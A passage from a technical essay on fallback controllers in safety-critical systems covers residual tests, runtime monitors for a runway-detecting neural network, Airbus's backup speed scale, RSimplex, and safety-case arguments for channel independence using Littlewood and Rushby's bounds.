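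In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned controller for the J-turn, a last-resort manoeuvre in which a car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. The controller had succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts in the conditions used to develop it. In 1,152 simulated trials with other settings, only 17 per cent met their standard, which required the car to complete the turn and be stable at the end.

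The drop is real, but those two percentages exaggerate the effect of changed conditions. The trials also varied two of the controller's own thresholds, and half of the twelve threshold combinations never worked. The best combination succeeded in 56 per cent of trials. No trial succeeded if the turn began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Without those trials, the best combination's success rate rises to 75 per cent.

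The results also depended on the success criterion. The test software's built-in score accepted a wider range of final headings and included the time after the controller had finished. By that score, the best threshold combination succeeded 54 per cent of the time, although the car never completed the turn under control with those settings. An assessor should therefore avoid judging a fallback by the score its developers used to train it.

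Tests in a real car then revealed a mistake in the simulator that its own output had not exposed. Chandra Shekar and colleagues performed two J-turns in a Mini Cooper, and both turned the car through nearly 180 degrees, as predicted. But the simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real car's, while its body rolled only about a tenth as much. More sideways acceleration should produce more roll, so the two simulated figures can't both be right. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is at fault.

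Both real turns were made at low speed in conditions that the simulator had marked as safe. This was safer for people nearby, but it left the dangerous conditions untested. Trials in supposedly safe conditions can still be informative, because a failure there shows that the simulator is wrong. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) uses this idea by running some real-system trials in regions where the predicted risk is low and updating the prediction after each trial.

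A more detailed simulator reduces the problem without removing it. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared the same driving tests on a small physical car and a faithful digital copy, and still found important differences. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) calculates a bound on the difference between a simple model and a detailed simulator, so that engineers can treat the difference as a disturbance when they design the controller. The bound covers only effects that the detailed simulator includes, so it doesn't account for ice if neither model includes it.

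Logged incidents can supply events that nobody thought to simulate. A tester can play a recording of two frozen angle-of-attack vanes into the autopilot and the stall protection and see how both respond. The recording is realistic only until a controller issues a command that differs from those given on the recorded flight. After that, the tester needs a simulator to work out what the sensors would have read.

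### Residual tests

In service, a system can compare what its sensors measure with what its model predicts. The difference is called the *residual*. For a measurement z, a prediction ẑ and an expected error with standard deviation σ, the test calculates

q = (z − ẑ)²/σ²

and raises an alarm if q exceeds a threshold. For several measurements at once, the formula is q = rᵀS⁻¹r, where r is the list of residuals and S describes their expected sizes and correlations.

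If the errors follow a bell curve, q exceeds 10.8 once in 1,000 readings. At ten readings a second, a threshold of 10.8 would cause a false alarm about every 100 seconds. A threshold of 25, or five standard deviations, reduces this to about one every two days.

Suppose a car brakes fully on ice. The model predicts a deceleration of 6.9 m/s², but the accelerometer measures 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then q = (5.4/0.5)², or about 117, and the alarm sounds at the first reading.

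If the car brakes gently on the same ice, at 1 m/s², the tyres can produce the deceleration the model predicts, so the residual test raises no alarm. Such a test reveals a wrong assumption only when the system does something that depends on it.

The test can also miss a fault that develops slowly. Suppose a car follows a lorry at a constant 30 metres while its radar reading drifts upwards by 0.2 metres a second. At each reading, the estimator predicts the distance and corrects its estimate by a fifth of the residual. The estimate therefore follows the drift, and the residual settles at only 0.1 metres. With σ = 0.5 metres, the drift adds 0.04 to the expected value of q. After 40 seconds, the estimate is almost 8 metres too long and no alarm has sounded. If the same 8-metre error had appeared suddenly, q would have been about 256.

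Summing q over many readings makes small residuals easier to detect. *IM-GIV* (2024) does this separately for satellite, inertial and camera measurements. In the radar example, though, the drift raises the expected total over 100 readings only from 100 to 104, while random noise alone takes the total above 149 in about one of every 1,000 such windows.

Longer windows also delay the alarm, as *Low-Cost Inertial Aiding for Deep-Urban Tightly-Coupled Multi-Antenna Precise GNSS* (2022) notes. The navigation system in that paper adds up its residuals and, if the total is too large, discards the main position estimate and continues with a less precise one from a second estimator. But it sometimes restarts the second estimator with a copy of the main estimate. If the main estimate already contains an undetected error, the second estimator starts with the same error.

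### Cross-checks between different kinds of measurement

Comparing the radar with a second radar of the same type would not help if the same layer of ice made both read too long. The two readings would agree, as those from the frozen vanes did on Lufthansa 1829. A cross-check is more useful when the measurements depend on different physical principles.

A radar measures distance from reflected radio waves, while a camera can track how large the lorry looks. In the drift example, the radar indicates that the lorry has moved from 30 metres away to 38. If it really had, it would look 21 per cent smaller. Its size in the camera image hasn't changed, so one of the measurements must be wrong.

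The check doesn't identify which source is wrong. For an emergency brake, the monitor can use the shorter distance, though this causes some needless stops. Other systems have no such safe choice. An aircraft can stall if it flies too slowly and suffer damage if it flies too fast, so using the lower airspeed reading isn't always safer. The crew needs a third source, such as the pitch and power values used on Lufthansa 1829.

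Cross-checks also rely on shared assumptions. Wet snow can cover a radar and a camera lens at once, and one clock error can affect every measurement that depends on time. The assessor should put each cross-check in the dependency graph and test it with the same injected faults as the controllers.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Some learned components have no second measurement to check their output against, so engineers monitor the operating conditions, the input or the network instead. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines all three for a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

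The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended approach path. The second measured the image's brightness, saturation, edges and randomness, and rejected values that were rare in the training data. The third examined the network's internal values and rejected results that didn't resemble its correct detections in training.

The researchers evaluated the monitors with three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). *Safety gain* is the hazard a monitor removes, *residual hazard* is the hazard that remains, and *availability cost* is the useful performance lost. In the landing study, safety gain was the share of images where the monitor rejected an error, residual hazard was the share where it accepted an error, and availability cost was the share where it rejected a correct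 result. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 |
| Flight conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Dario and colleagues regard the monitors as complementary, and the figures support this. If the three monitors had missed errors independently, 10.0 per cent of images would have contained an undetected error, close to the measured 10.5 per cent.

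Monitors that rejected images at random would also miss errors independently, so independence alone doesn't show that the monitors can detect errors. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of all images. Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8 per cent of all images, including misclassified images that made up 9.7 per cent of the total. Random rejection at the same rate would have caught 8.2 per cent. Among the images that the monitors accepted, the network was still wrong 17.7 per cent of the time. The residual hazard halved mostly because the monitors rejected so many images.

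The monitors differed more when the researchers degraded the images. With the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images. The image monitor rejected every image, while the one that used the network's internal values caught only 6 per cent of the errors. The noise that disrupted the network also disrupted the values this monitor relied on, so the monitor failed too. But with moderate frosted blur, the image monitor caught only 16 per cent of the errors.

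The study counted every rejected error as a hazard removed and didn't simulate what the aircraft would do next. A real aircraft would then need another way to find the runway, or enough height and fuel to go around. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

Monitors can also become less accurate after release. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms through monitors that predict failure. They measured how often a failing run received a higher risk score than a successful run of the same task, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A fixed monitor scored 62 per cent on its original task and 54 per cent after an unannounced change of task and control software. A version that learned from the outcome of each run scored 66 per cent after the change.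 Learning this way requires failed runs, which are acceptable when a robot arm drops an object but not when an aircraft is landing.

### What an alarm can achieve

An alarm helps only if the system still has a response whose assumptions hold and enough time to carry it out. Spotorno and colleagues similarly require evidence that the monitor detects a hazard early enough and that the fallback can then keep the system in its safe set.

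In the ice example, the residual test correctly raised an alarm at the first reading after full braking began. By then the car was already too close to the lorry to stop, since stopping on this ice takes 76.5 metres. The only response available was full braking, which was already failing.

Suppose instead that the car checks the road's grip earlier, by briefly trying to brake at 5 m/s². The ice allows only 1.5, so q is about 49 and the alarm sounds. If the lorry is 100 metres away at that moment, the car has 23.5 metres to spare, so at 15 m/s it must start its final stop within 1.6 seconds. Frequent checks of this kind would annoy passengers and surprise drivers behind, so the car would need some sign of ice, such as a low air temperature, before each check.

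That limit rules out a slow human response. Chen and colleagues assumed that drivers normally react in 2.5 seconds. In their simulations of steering faults, drivers who reacted in 1 second prevented 78 per cent of accidents, and those who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40 per cent. In satellite navigation, *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) builds such a limit into the test itself by setting a maximum acceptable delay for detecting a fault.

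The right response also depends on which assumption has failed. If the radar and camera disagree about the distance, full braking is still available because it doesn't depend on the distance measurement. If a drone's inertial sensors fail just above the ground, it should finish landing, but at 100 metres it may do better to fly home. If a single alarm always triggers the same fallback, the response can't vary in this way.

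Alarms give the most warning of latent faults, such as leaking brakes. If a leak halves the braking force, the model predicts a deceleration of 4 m/s² when the car slows at only 2 m/s². With the same accelerometer, the leak adds 16 to the expected value of q for each reading. Over ten readings during an ordinary stop, q should total about 170 instead of 10, so the car can go to a garage before it needs its emergency brake.

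## Designing a fallback that shares fewer assumptions

Designers can remove arrows from the dependency graph so that the system has a response that still works after an alarm. The table lists six ways to do this for a car's planner and emergency brake.

| Measure | What it removes | What stays shared | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor of a different physical kind | Errors peculiar to one kind of sensor, such as a radar offset | Weather that affects both kinds | Extra hardware, often with lower accuracy |
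| A separate state estimator | Mistakes in the primary's estimation software and its error bound | Raw sensor data, unless the sensors are separate too | A second estimator to build, and a rule for disagreements |
| A worst-case bound instead of an estimated parameter | Errors in the estimate | Events beyond the bound | Lower speeds or earlier takeovers |
| A control law that needs fewer measurements | Faults in the measurements it no longer uses | Actuators, and whatever the monitor measures | Cruder control |
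| Separate data and teams | Gaps in one dataset and one team's mistakes | The specification, and situations that neither dataset includes | Higher development costs and less communication |
| Separate power and computing | Voltage drops and stalled processors | Sensor data and the plant model | Weight, space and money |

### Airspeed without the airspeed probes

Airbus has built a fallback that uses a different physical source from the pitot probes that measure airspeed. Ice, water, volcanic ash or an insect's nest can block these probes. Airbus' *Safety First #05* (2007) warns that two or even all three of an aircraft's air data units can then supply identical wrong data, so the crew shouldn't automatically reject the unit that disagrees. Pilots traditionally fell back on tables of pitch angles and engine thrusts. They also had to leave one air data unit switched on, because the stall warning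 depended on it.

The *backup speed scale* replaces those tables with guidance based on the angle of attack. In steady flight, a slower aircraft needs a larger angle of attack to produce the same lift. The standard lift equation therefore gives the airspeed as

V = √(2nW / (ρ₀S·C_L(α))).

W is the aircraft's weight, n is the load factor (lift divided by weight), ρ₀ is the density of air at sea level, S is the wing area and C_L(α) is the lift coefficient at angle of attack α. The formula doesn't use pitot probe readings.

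To use the scale, the crew switches off all three air data units. Coloured bands then replace the normal speed display, and GPS altitude replaces pressure altitude. The pilots adjust pitch and thrust to stay in the green band, which is above the stall speed and below the speeds that could damage the aircraft. Airbus also had to reroute the angle-of-attack readings through the inertial units, because the readings had previously come through the air data units and switching those off would have removed the backup's input.

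The scale exists because of extreme icing, but the vanes that measure angle of attack are exposed to the same weather as the pitot probes. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2018) warns that the scale can be wrong if ice affects two of the vanes at once. It required a new emergency procedure in the flight manuals of A320-family aircraft, about 1,250 of them on the US register. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* describes an aircraft on which every angle-of-attack sensor became blocked during one climb.

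Airbus intended the scale only for use below about 25,000 feet, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0257R1* (2018) states that it disconnects above that height. This is probably because a wing stalls at a smaller angle as the Mach number rises, and the aircraft normally calculates its Mach number from the air data that the crew has switched off. The scale would not have been available when Air France 447's probes iced up at 35,000 feet.

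A newer version, described in Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, combines the angle of attack with the aircraft's weight and load factor to display a speed in knots. This speed is accurate to within 15 knots, and the display strikes through the last digit as a reminder of this margin. Pilots can switch back to the normal reading when the probes recover, as they usually do after icing. The extra precision depends on the further assumption that the weight is correct. By the formula above, a weight 10 per cent too low makes a true speed of 250 knots appear as about 237.

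The same upgrade lets the autopilot work with fewer measurements. The autopilot originally disconnected unless at least two independent airspeed sources agreed. Now it can continue with one source checked against the backup speed, or with the backup speed alone, although it can't land the aircraft automatically in either case. If the backup speed fails too, the autopilot can still hold level flight and a heading with the flaps and slats retracted, and the automatic thrust keeps the speed near the middle of the safe range.

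This is a good way to arrange fallbacks because the system drops functions one at a time as its measurements fail. But it also adds a dependency: the autopilot's backup speed now relies on the angle-of-attack vanes, which the stall protection already used.

### Separate estimates, teams and computers

A fallback with its own estimator avoids mistakes in the primary's software, but it also needs its own sensors to avoid faults in the raw data. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a design that separates both the estimators and the sensors. Many self-driving cars use cameras for some parts of the scene and radar or lidar for others, then combine the results into one model. Mobileye's camera subsystem and its radar-lidar subsystem each build a complete model of the scene. The company has one development car that drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. The design is expensive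 because each subsystem has to be good enough to drive the car.

*Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices* (Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2013) describes how Airbus made its secondary flight computers different from the primary ones. In the generation before the A380, the secondary computers had simpler control laws, different processors and different hardware suppliers, and separate teams wrote the software for the two types in different languages. On the A380, Thales supplied the primary computers and Diehl Aerospace the secondary ones. Thales is a partner in Diehl Aerospace, a joint venture, so an assessor can't assume that two supplier names mean two unrelated companies.

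Boeing planned to use separate software teams for the three processors inside each of the 777's primary flight computers, but dropped the idea. It expected the teams to be difficult to manage and doubted that separate programs would avoid common errors. It also worried that keeping the teams apart would limit the conversations in which engineers correct mistakes in the requirements. Instead, one team wrote the software, and Boeing relied on three different processors and three different compilers for diversity.

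Boeing's concern about requirements is particularly relevant to shared assumptions, because two isolated teams given the same wrong braking figure will not hear each other's doubts about it. Wood and colleagues also summarise a British research programme on software for nuclear plants, which found that letting teams share some information, such as known flaws in the requirements, may make the finished system more reliable. A sensible compromise is to let the teams discuss problems in the specification but keep their designs and code separate.

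Separate hardware is easier to justify. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes BlueBox, a version of Simplex that runs the primary and the verified fallback on isolated hardware, so the primary can't take processor time or memory from the fallback. The review also describes BFT++, in which the backup controller receives the primary's sensor inputs after a short delay. If an input crashes the primary, the delay leaves time to stop that input from reaching the backup. The plant needs enough inertia to stay stable while the controller resets.

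A delay helps against a single bad message, but not against a lasting change. Ariane 5's horizontal bias would have stayed out of range, so a delayed standby unit would have failed a moment later.

### The price of a weaker assumption

A fallback that assumes very low friction needs no estimate of the road's grip, but it must drive more slowly. If a car can see 60 metres ahead and must be able to stop within that distance, its speed can't exceed √(2μg × 60), where μ is the assumed friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. This formula omits the delay before the brakes respond.

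| Assumed friction | Highest safe speed with 60 m of visibility | Visibility needed at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 103 km/h | 56 m |
| 0.3 | 68 km/h | 131 m |
| 0.1 | 39 km/h | 393 m |

Assuming a friction coefficient of 0.1 covers most icy roads, but it limits the car to about 39 km/h even on a dry road, which few passengers would accept. Longer-range sensors would help only on straight, open roads, because no sensor can detect obstacles 393 metres away around a bend.

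Even this bound isn't safe on its own. Suppose the car is travelling at 39 km/h on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 when the road begins to slope downhill at 5 per cent. Gravity cancels half the braking, so the stopping distance doubles to 120 metres. On a dry road, the same slope would add less than a tenth to the stopping distance. Designers who make one bound much weaker must therefore recheck the others.

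The car could assume a friction of 0.1 only when the air temperature is below 5 °C, which would let it drive faster for most of the year. But the fallback would then depend on a thermometer and on the assumption that roads are never that slippery in warmer weather, which spilled diesel would make false. If the planner used the same thermometer to decide when to slow down, one faulty sensor would give both controllers the wrong temperature.

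### RSimplex

Wang and colleagues designed the *RSimplex* architecture for software faults and physical damage that occur together. It detects a change in the plant and corrects for it, so the system doesn't have to operate as if the worst change had already happened.

Ordinary Simplex handles only software faults. After damage to the plant, the fallback can be unable to control a state that is inside the invariant set calculated for the healthy plant. Robust controllers can cope with damage, but they rely on the control software working. *RSimplex* uses a robust controller as the fallback and assumes that software failures occur only in the primary.

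The plant model is

ẋ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t).

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, u is the command, and A and B are known matrices. The unknown function f represents everything the model leaves out. It is small while the plant is healthy and changes whenever part of the plant fails.

Rearranging the equation gives f = ẋ − Ax − Bu, but calculating ẋ directly from noisy measurements would amplify the noise. The monitor instead calculates a *low-pass filtered* version of f, which keeps slow changes and suppresses fast ones. This doesn't require differentiating the measurements. Wang and colleagues prove that the result equals the filtered f exactly for any commands the primary sends, including faulty ones.

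Two rules can trigger the fallback:

1. The *uncertainty rule* switches when the filtered f is larger than a healthy plant could produce. Engineers specify constants l₀ and b₀ such that a healthy plant's f is never larger than l₀‖x‖ + b₀. The monitor passes this limit through the same filter to get a threshold.
2. The *envelope rule* is the usual Simplex rule, which switches when the state reaches the edge of the safety envelope and is about to leave.

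The simpler of Wang and colleagues' two proposed fallbacks sends the command u = Kx − σ once it takes control, where Kx is the normal feedback and σ is the filtered estimate of f. Subtracting σ cancels most of the damage's effect, so the damaged plant stays within a distance ε of the path an ideal, undamaged plant would follow. The safety envelope is therefore the ideal plant's invariant set, shrunk by at least ε on every side.

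The size of that margin is

ε = δ(ρ + b/L) / (1 − δ),

where ρ bounds the ideal plant's state, b and L bound the damage, and δ measures how much of the damage's effect the correction misses. If ρ + b/L is 2, then ε is 0.22 when δ is 0.1 but 2 when δ is 0.5. A faster filter reduces δ, but it can also make the control loop less stable. Stronger feedback reduces δ too, but it can shrink the envelope, in some cases to nothing.

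### The pendulum and aircraft simulations

The first test simulated a cart balancing a pendulum, much like the one whose software the audience sabotaged in 1995, but this time the damage was physical. Four seconds in, a wheel fault raised the cart's friction coefficient to 10 while the primary was sending random commands. The filtered f exceeded its threshold almost immediately. When the researchers let the fallback take over, the pendulum swung slightly, stayed within its limits and settled upright.

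They then simulated an aircraft's pitching motion and injected a fault that tripled the size of the unknown disturbances. Over 5,000 runs with different starting states and fault times, the monitor detected the fault within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 per cent of cases.

The filter can hide a fault that oscillates quickly. In another run, the disturbance again tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6, but its frequency rose from 2.5 to 150 cycles a second. The filter passes only about 11 per cent of a signal that fast, so the faulty disturbance measured about 0.06 after filtering, less than the healthy one, and the uncertainty rule didn't respond. If such a fault pushes the aircraft off course, the envelope rule should still catch it, but later, and the aircraft takes much longer to settle.

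Software faults also require the envelope rule, because they don't change the plant. In one simulation, the primary began sending random commands at 0.25 seconds, and the envelope rule switched to the fallback at 0.56 seconds. The fallback then kept the aircraft safe through two physical failures, at 1 and 2 seconds.

Because the margin ε makes the envelope smaller, the fallback may take over more often than necessary. Wang and colleagues enlarged the envelope by preparing three fallbacks with different feedback settings. Each has its own envelope, and the monitor selects one whose envelope contains the current state. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) presents a similar method for ordinary Simplex. The method switches between several fallbacks and calculates their safe regions at runtime to give the primary more freedom.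 It kept a path-following robot safe when the researchers injected faults.

### What RSimplex still assumes

Engineers have to know in advance the largest change each possible failure could cause. The proof uses those limits to calculate ε, so unexpectedly severe damage invalidates the envelope. Failures must also be separated by some minimum time. A bird strike that damaged several parts of an aircraft in quick succession could violate both assumptions.

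The third assumption is that no sensor or actuator fails. The monitor, the fallback and the envelope rule all use the same measured state. If a sensor fault adds a constant error e to that state, the monitor's result shifts by −Ae, and the fallback compensates for a disturbance that doesn't exist.

Some sensor errors don't even produce that signal. The cart's position doesn't affect the acceleration of the cart or pendulum, so the position column of A is all zeros. A constant error in the measured position therefore doesn't change the monitor's calculation. The envelope rule uses the same wrong position, so the cart could reach the end of its track without triggering either rule.

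The proof also doesn't cover the icy road. In the proof, the unknown function f can depend on the state and the time, but not on the command. On ice, gentle braking works normally and only hard braking falls short, so the error depends on the command, as it would with a failed actuator. The fallback would try to correct the error by braking harder, but the tyres can't supply more braking force.

*RSimplex* replaces one important shared assumption, that the plant still behaves as it did when engineers modelled it, with weaker ones. It is a good choice for damage that leaves the actuators with force to spare. The published results are all from simulations, and Wang and colleagues list sensor and actuator failures as open problems. They also note that serious damage would probably change the safety limits. For example, a cracked wing may not withstand a manoeuvre that was safe before it cracked.

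### When a more different fallback is worse

Making the fallback differ more from the primary controller can also make the system less safe. The second data source is often less accurate than the first. Airbus's backup speed, for example, has a 15-knot tolerance. The second source also gets less use, so its weaknesses can take longer to emerge. Airbus described the original backup speed scale in 2007, but the procedure for two iced vanes entered the A320 flight manuals only in 2017.

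Suppose one fallback shares the primary's radar. It fails whenever the radar does, and in 1 in 1,000 of the primary's other failures. A second fallback uses a different, cruder sensor that radar faults don't affect, but it fails in 1 in 20 of the primary's failures. The second is better only if radar faults cause more than about 5 per cent of the primary's failures, so an assessor should estimate that share before recommending the cruder sensor.

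Needless takeovers can cause accidents too. Suppose the cruder sensor triggers one needless emergency stop every 10,000 kilometres, and one in 1,000 of these stops leads to a rear-end collision, which makes one collision every 10 million kilometres. If the shared radar fault would have caused one collision every 50 million kilometres, the new fallback causes five collisions for each one it prevents.

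To reduce needless stops, Bansal and colleagues let their safety layer use learned lane estimates, which added a dependency shared with the primary controller. A fallback can avoid this trade-off with a milder response, such as slowing down when the two sensors disagree and stopping only when the danger is clear.

These objections apply most strongly to replacing a good shared sensor. Adding a second sensor while keeping the first lets the monitor compare their readings, but the designers still have to decide what the car does when the readings differ.

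### What no redesign can separate

The primary and fallback controllers can have different sensors, computers and teams, but they act on the same plant. In a car, both depend on the same tyres and road. Engineers can prepare both controllers for ice, but they can't remove this shared dependence.

Primary and fallback controllers usually share actuators too, but they can be partly separated. Wood and colleagues report that Airbus's primary and secondary flight computers use partly different control elements. Similarly, an electric car could slow itself with its motor if the brake fluid leaked. But the motor and the brakes both act through the tyres, so neither can slow the car harder than the tyres' grip on the road allows.

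The controllers also share a definition of what counts as safe. Austria's railways partly separated even this in the Elektra signalling system, first installed in 1989. One channel sets routes and signals, and a second must confirm each action before it takes place. Wood and colleagues explain that the first channel's specification came from functional requirements and the second's from the railway authority's operating regulations, so a mistake in one document didn't automatically enter both channels. But railway signalling generally treats a stopped train as safe, and a fire in a tunnel would make that assumption false for both channels.

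## Arguing in a safety case that the assumptions are independent

Both controllers act on the same plant, so no redesign can remove every assumption they share. Before the system enters service, its developers have to persuade a regulator or an independent assessor that the remaining shared assumptions are acceptable. They usually do this in a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The argument starts with a claim about how often an accident may happen and splits it into smaller claims until evidence such as a proof or test result can support each one.

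### The steps of the argument

For the car, the main claim might be that, on a named set of roads, the primary and fallback controllers fail together on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. The argument for this claim has four steps.

1. The lists of assumptions are nearly complete. The evidence is the method that produced them and a check by people outside the design team.
2. For every shared assumption, the developers have either removed the sharing or justified it. They might add a second battery, for example, but leave gravity alone.
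3. The developers have traced each foreseeable event to everything it would make false, and tested the pair with the worst of these events.
4. The developers have stated the remaining doubt, and somebody with the authority to do so has accepted it.

A second team can help estimate how many assumptions the first step missed. Suppose one team lists 40 assumptions and another lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If its 30 assumptions are also 60 per cent of all the assumptions, there are 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 between them, so about four are missing from both. This estimate is too low if the teams tend to overlook the same assumptions, which is the problem the safety case is about.

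Developers often justify a shared assumption by restricting how people use the system. They might keep the car off the road in freezing weather so that the assumed braking deceleration of 8 m/s² remains valid. The claim then depends on the weather forecast and on the staff who act on it, so both belong in the dependency graph.

Wood and colleagues describe the two digital shutdown systems of the second reactor at Khmelnitsky in Ukraine. The systems sit in different rooms and use different sensors, with cables in separate ducts. Separate teams designed them, and separate teams tested them. Each measure prevents a specific problem, such as a fire in one room or one programmer's mistake, from disabling both systems. But one company supplied both systems, their logic chips come from the same manufacturer, and both receive data from the equipment that monitors the reactor's neutrons and control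 rods. A safety case would have to explain why a fault arising from any of these shared sources could not disable both systems.

At Dukovany in the Czech Republic, two protection subsystems run on identical processors and networks. They detect each type of emergency from different physical measurements, so their programs receive different inputs. The argument for independence is that they should have no common stimulus except the event that starts the emergency. That exception is difficult because the starting event could falsify an assumption that both subsystems make, as ice does for the car.

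### A channel that may be perfect

The fourth step often needs a number. Littlewood and Rushby derived a way to calculate one from a problem at Sizewell B, a reactor with two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no faults. The requirement was that the system fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so it might have no design faults.

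Channel A is the complex channel and channel B is the simple one. The probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand is p_A. B is *perfect* if it would never fail, however many demands it met, and p_B is the probability that it is imperfect. A p_B of 0.01 can be pictured as one in 100 channels built and checked the same way containing a fault.

If A works, the system is safe whatever B does. If A fails and B is perfect, the system is also safe. That leaves only the case where A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst here, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Therefore

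P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities is wrong when both channels sometimes fail, because a demand that A fails on is probably hard for B too. But A's failure doesn't change whether B contains a fault, because B either had one before the demand arrived or didn't. A hard demand can only affect how often an imperfect B fails, and the bound already assumes that an imperfect B always fails. The formula therefore uses the probability that B is imperfect instead of the probability that B fails, so it doesn't need the covariance term used for two fallible channels.

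The drawback of this bound is its pessimism. It gives B no credit if B has a fault, even one that would matter in only one of every 1,000 failures of A.

### The doubts common to both channels

The independence holds only if p_A and p_B are known. An assessor has only beliefs about these values, and those beliefs can be linked. For example, an assessor who sees A fail a test may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less too.

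Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, p_A is 0.0005 and p_B is 0.005. Otherwise both are 11 times higher, at 0.0055 and 0.055. The assessor should multiply p_A by p_B within each case and then average the products, which gives 3.25 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the average p_A of 0.001 by the average p_B of 0.01 would give only 10⁻⁵.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with such links by moving them into a separate term, C. This is the probability that something common to both channels is wrong, such as a requirement. They assume that the system then fails on every demand. If P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates of p_A and p_B, and C has absorbed every link between them, the bound becomes

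P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B ≤ C + P_A × P_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C. They think 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for genuine common causes, but C also has to cover the links between beliefs. The 10⁻⁵ figure comes from the British practice of setting a *claim limit*, the lowest failure probability that assessors will accept however strong the evidence. The limit is commonly 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a whole system, and the recommended limit for common-cause faults in civil nuclear plants is 10⁻⁵.

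With P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If better engineering reduced P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would stay just above 10⁻⁵ because C contributes 10⁻⁵ by itself.

An assessor shouldn't adopt C = 10⁻⁵ without checking it. In the example with linked beliefs, adding that value to the product gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is less than the correct 3.25 × 10⁻⁵. C would have to be at least 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ there.

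A result by Littlewood and Povyakalo avoids C. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to at most 15 per cent, however the beliefs about p_A and p_B are linked. But the result doesn't limit how unreliable the system might be in the remaining 15 per cent.

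The estimates need different kinds of evidence. Random testing under realistic conditions can support a P_A as low as about 10⁻⁴. For P_B, Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible if the channel is very simple or has a machine-checked proof. A single failure in B's final tests would prove that B is imperfect, so the claim would no longer hold and the developers would have to replace the whole channel.

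### Perfect monitors of the wrong thing

A primary controller runs continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby measure the reliability of monitored systems in failures per hour. Their bound is M + F_A × P_B, where F_A is the primary's failure rate, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from anything the primary and monitor share, such as sensors. If F_A is 10⁻⁴ per hour, P_B is 10⁻³ and M is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 90 per cent of which comes from the shared parts.

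Littlewood and Rushby then discuss two incidents in which the monitor's logic was not the problem. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system rated healthier had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft used its warning only if both computers had failed. This made the monitor depend on the system it was monitoring. Littlewood and Rushby think the rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms.

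In May 1997, American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled and rolled faster than 40 degrees a second. A monitor treated any roll rate above that as impossible and therefore as evidence of a failed data connection. It triggered a reset, and the main instrument displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

The monitor on flight 903 worked as specified, so proving its software correct would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitored property is a model of something outside the computer, and that the model can fit well on one demand and badly on the next. It therefore has a degree of reliability and should not be called perfect. They recommend monitoring properties taken directly from the safety case. On the A340, a monitor that checked how fuel was distributed between the tanks would probably have raised the alarm much earlier.

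### Adding the chance of an invalidating event

The same reasoning applies to the fallback's plant model, but Littlewood and Rushby's formula has no term for it. The extension below is not part of their published result.

Suppose engineers have proved that the car's monitor and emergency brake never fail as long as the friction coefficient is 0.7. Under the strict definition of perfection, the brake is certainly imperfect because the car will eventually drive on ice, so P_B is 1 and the proof earns no credit. It is more useful to call channel B perfect if it never fails *while its assumptions hold*, and to count demands outside those assumptions separately.

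Let q be the probability that a demand coincides with an event that makes B's plant model false. Then

P(system fails) = q × P(fails, given the event) + (1 − q) × P(fails, given no event).

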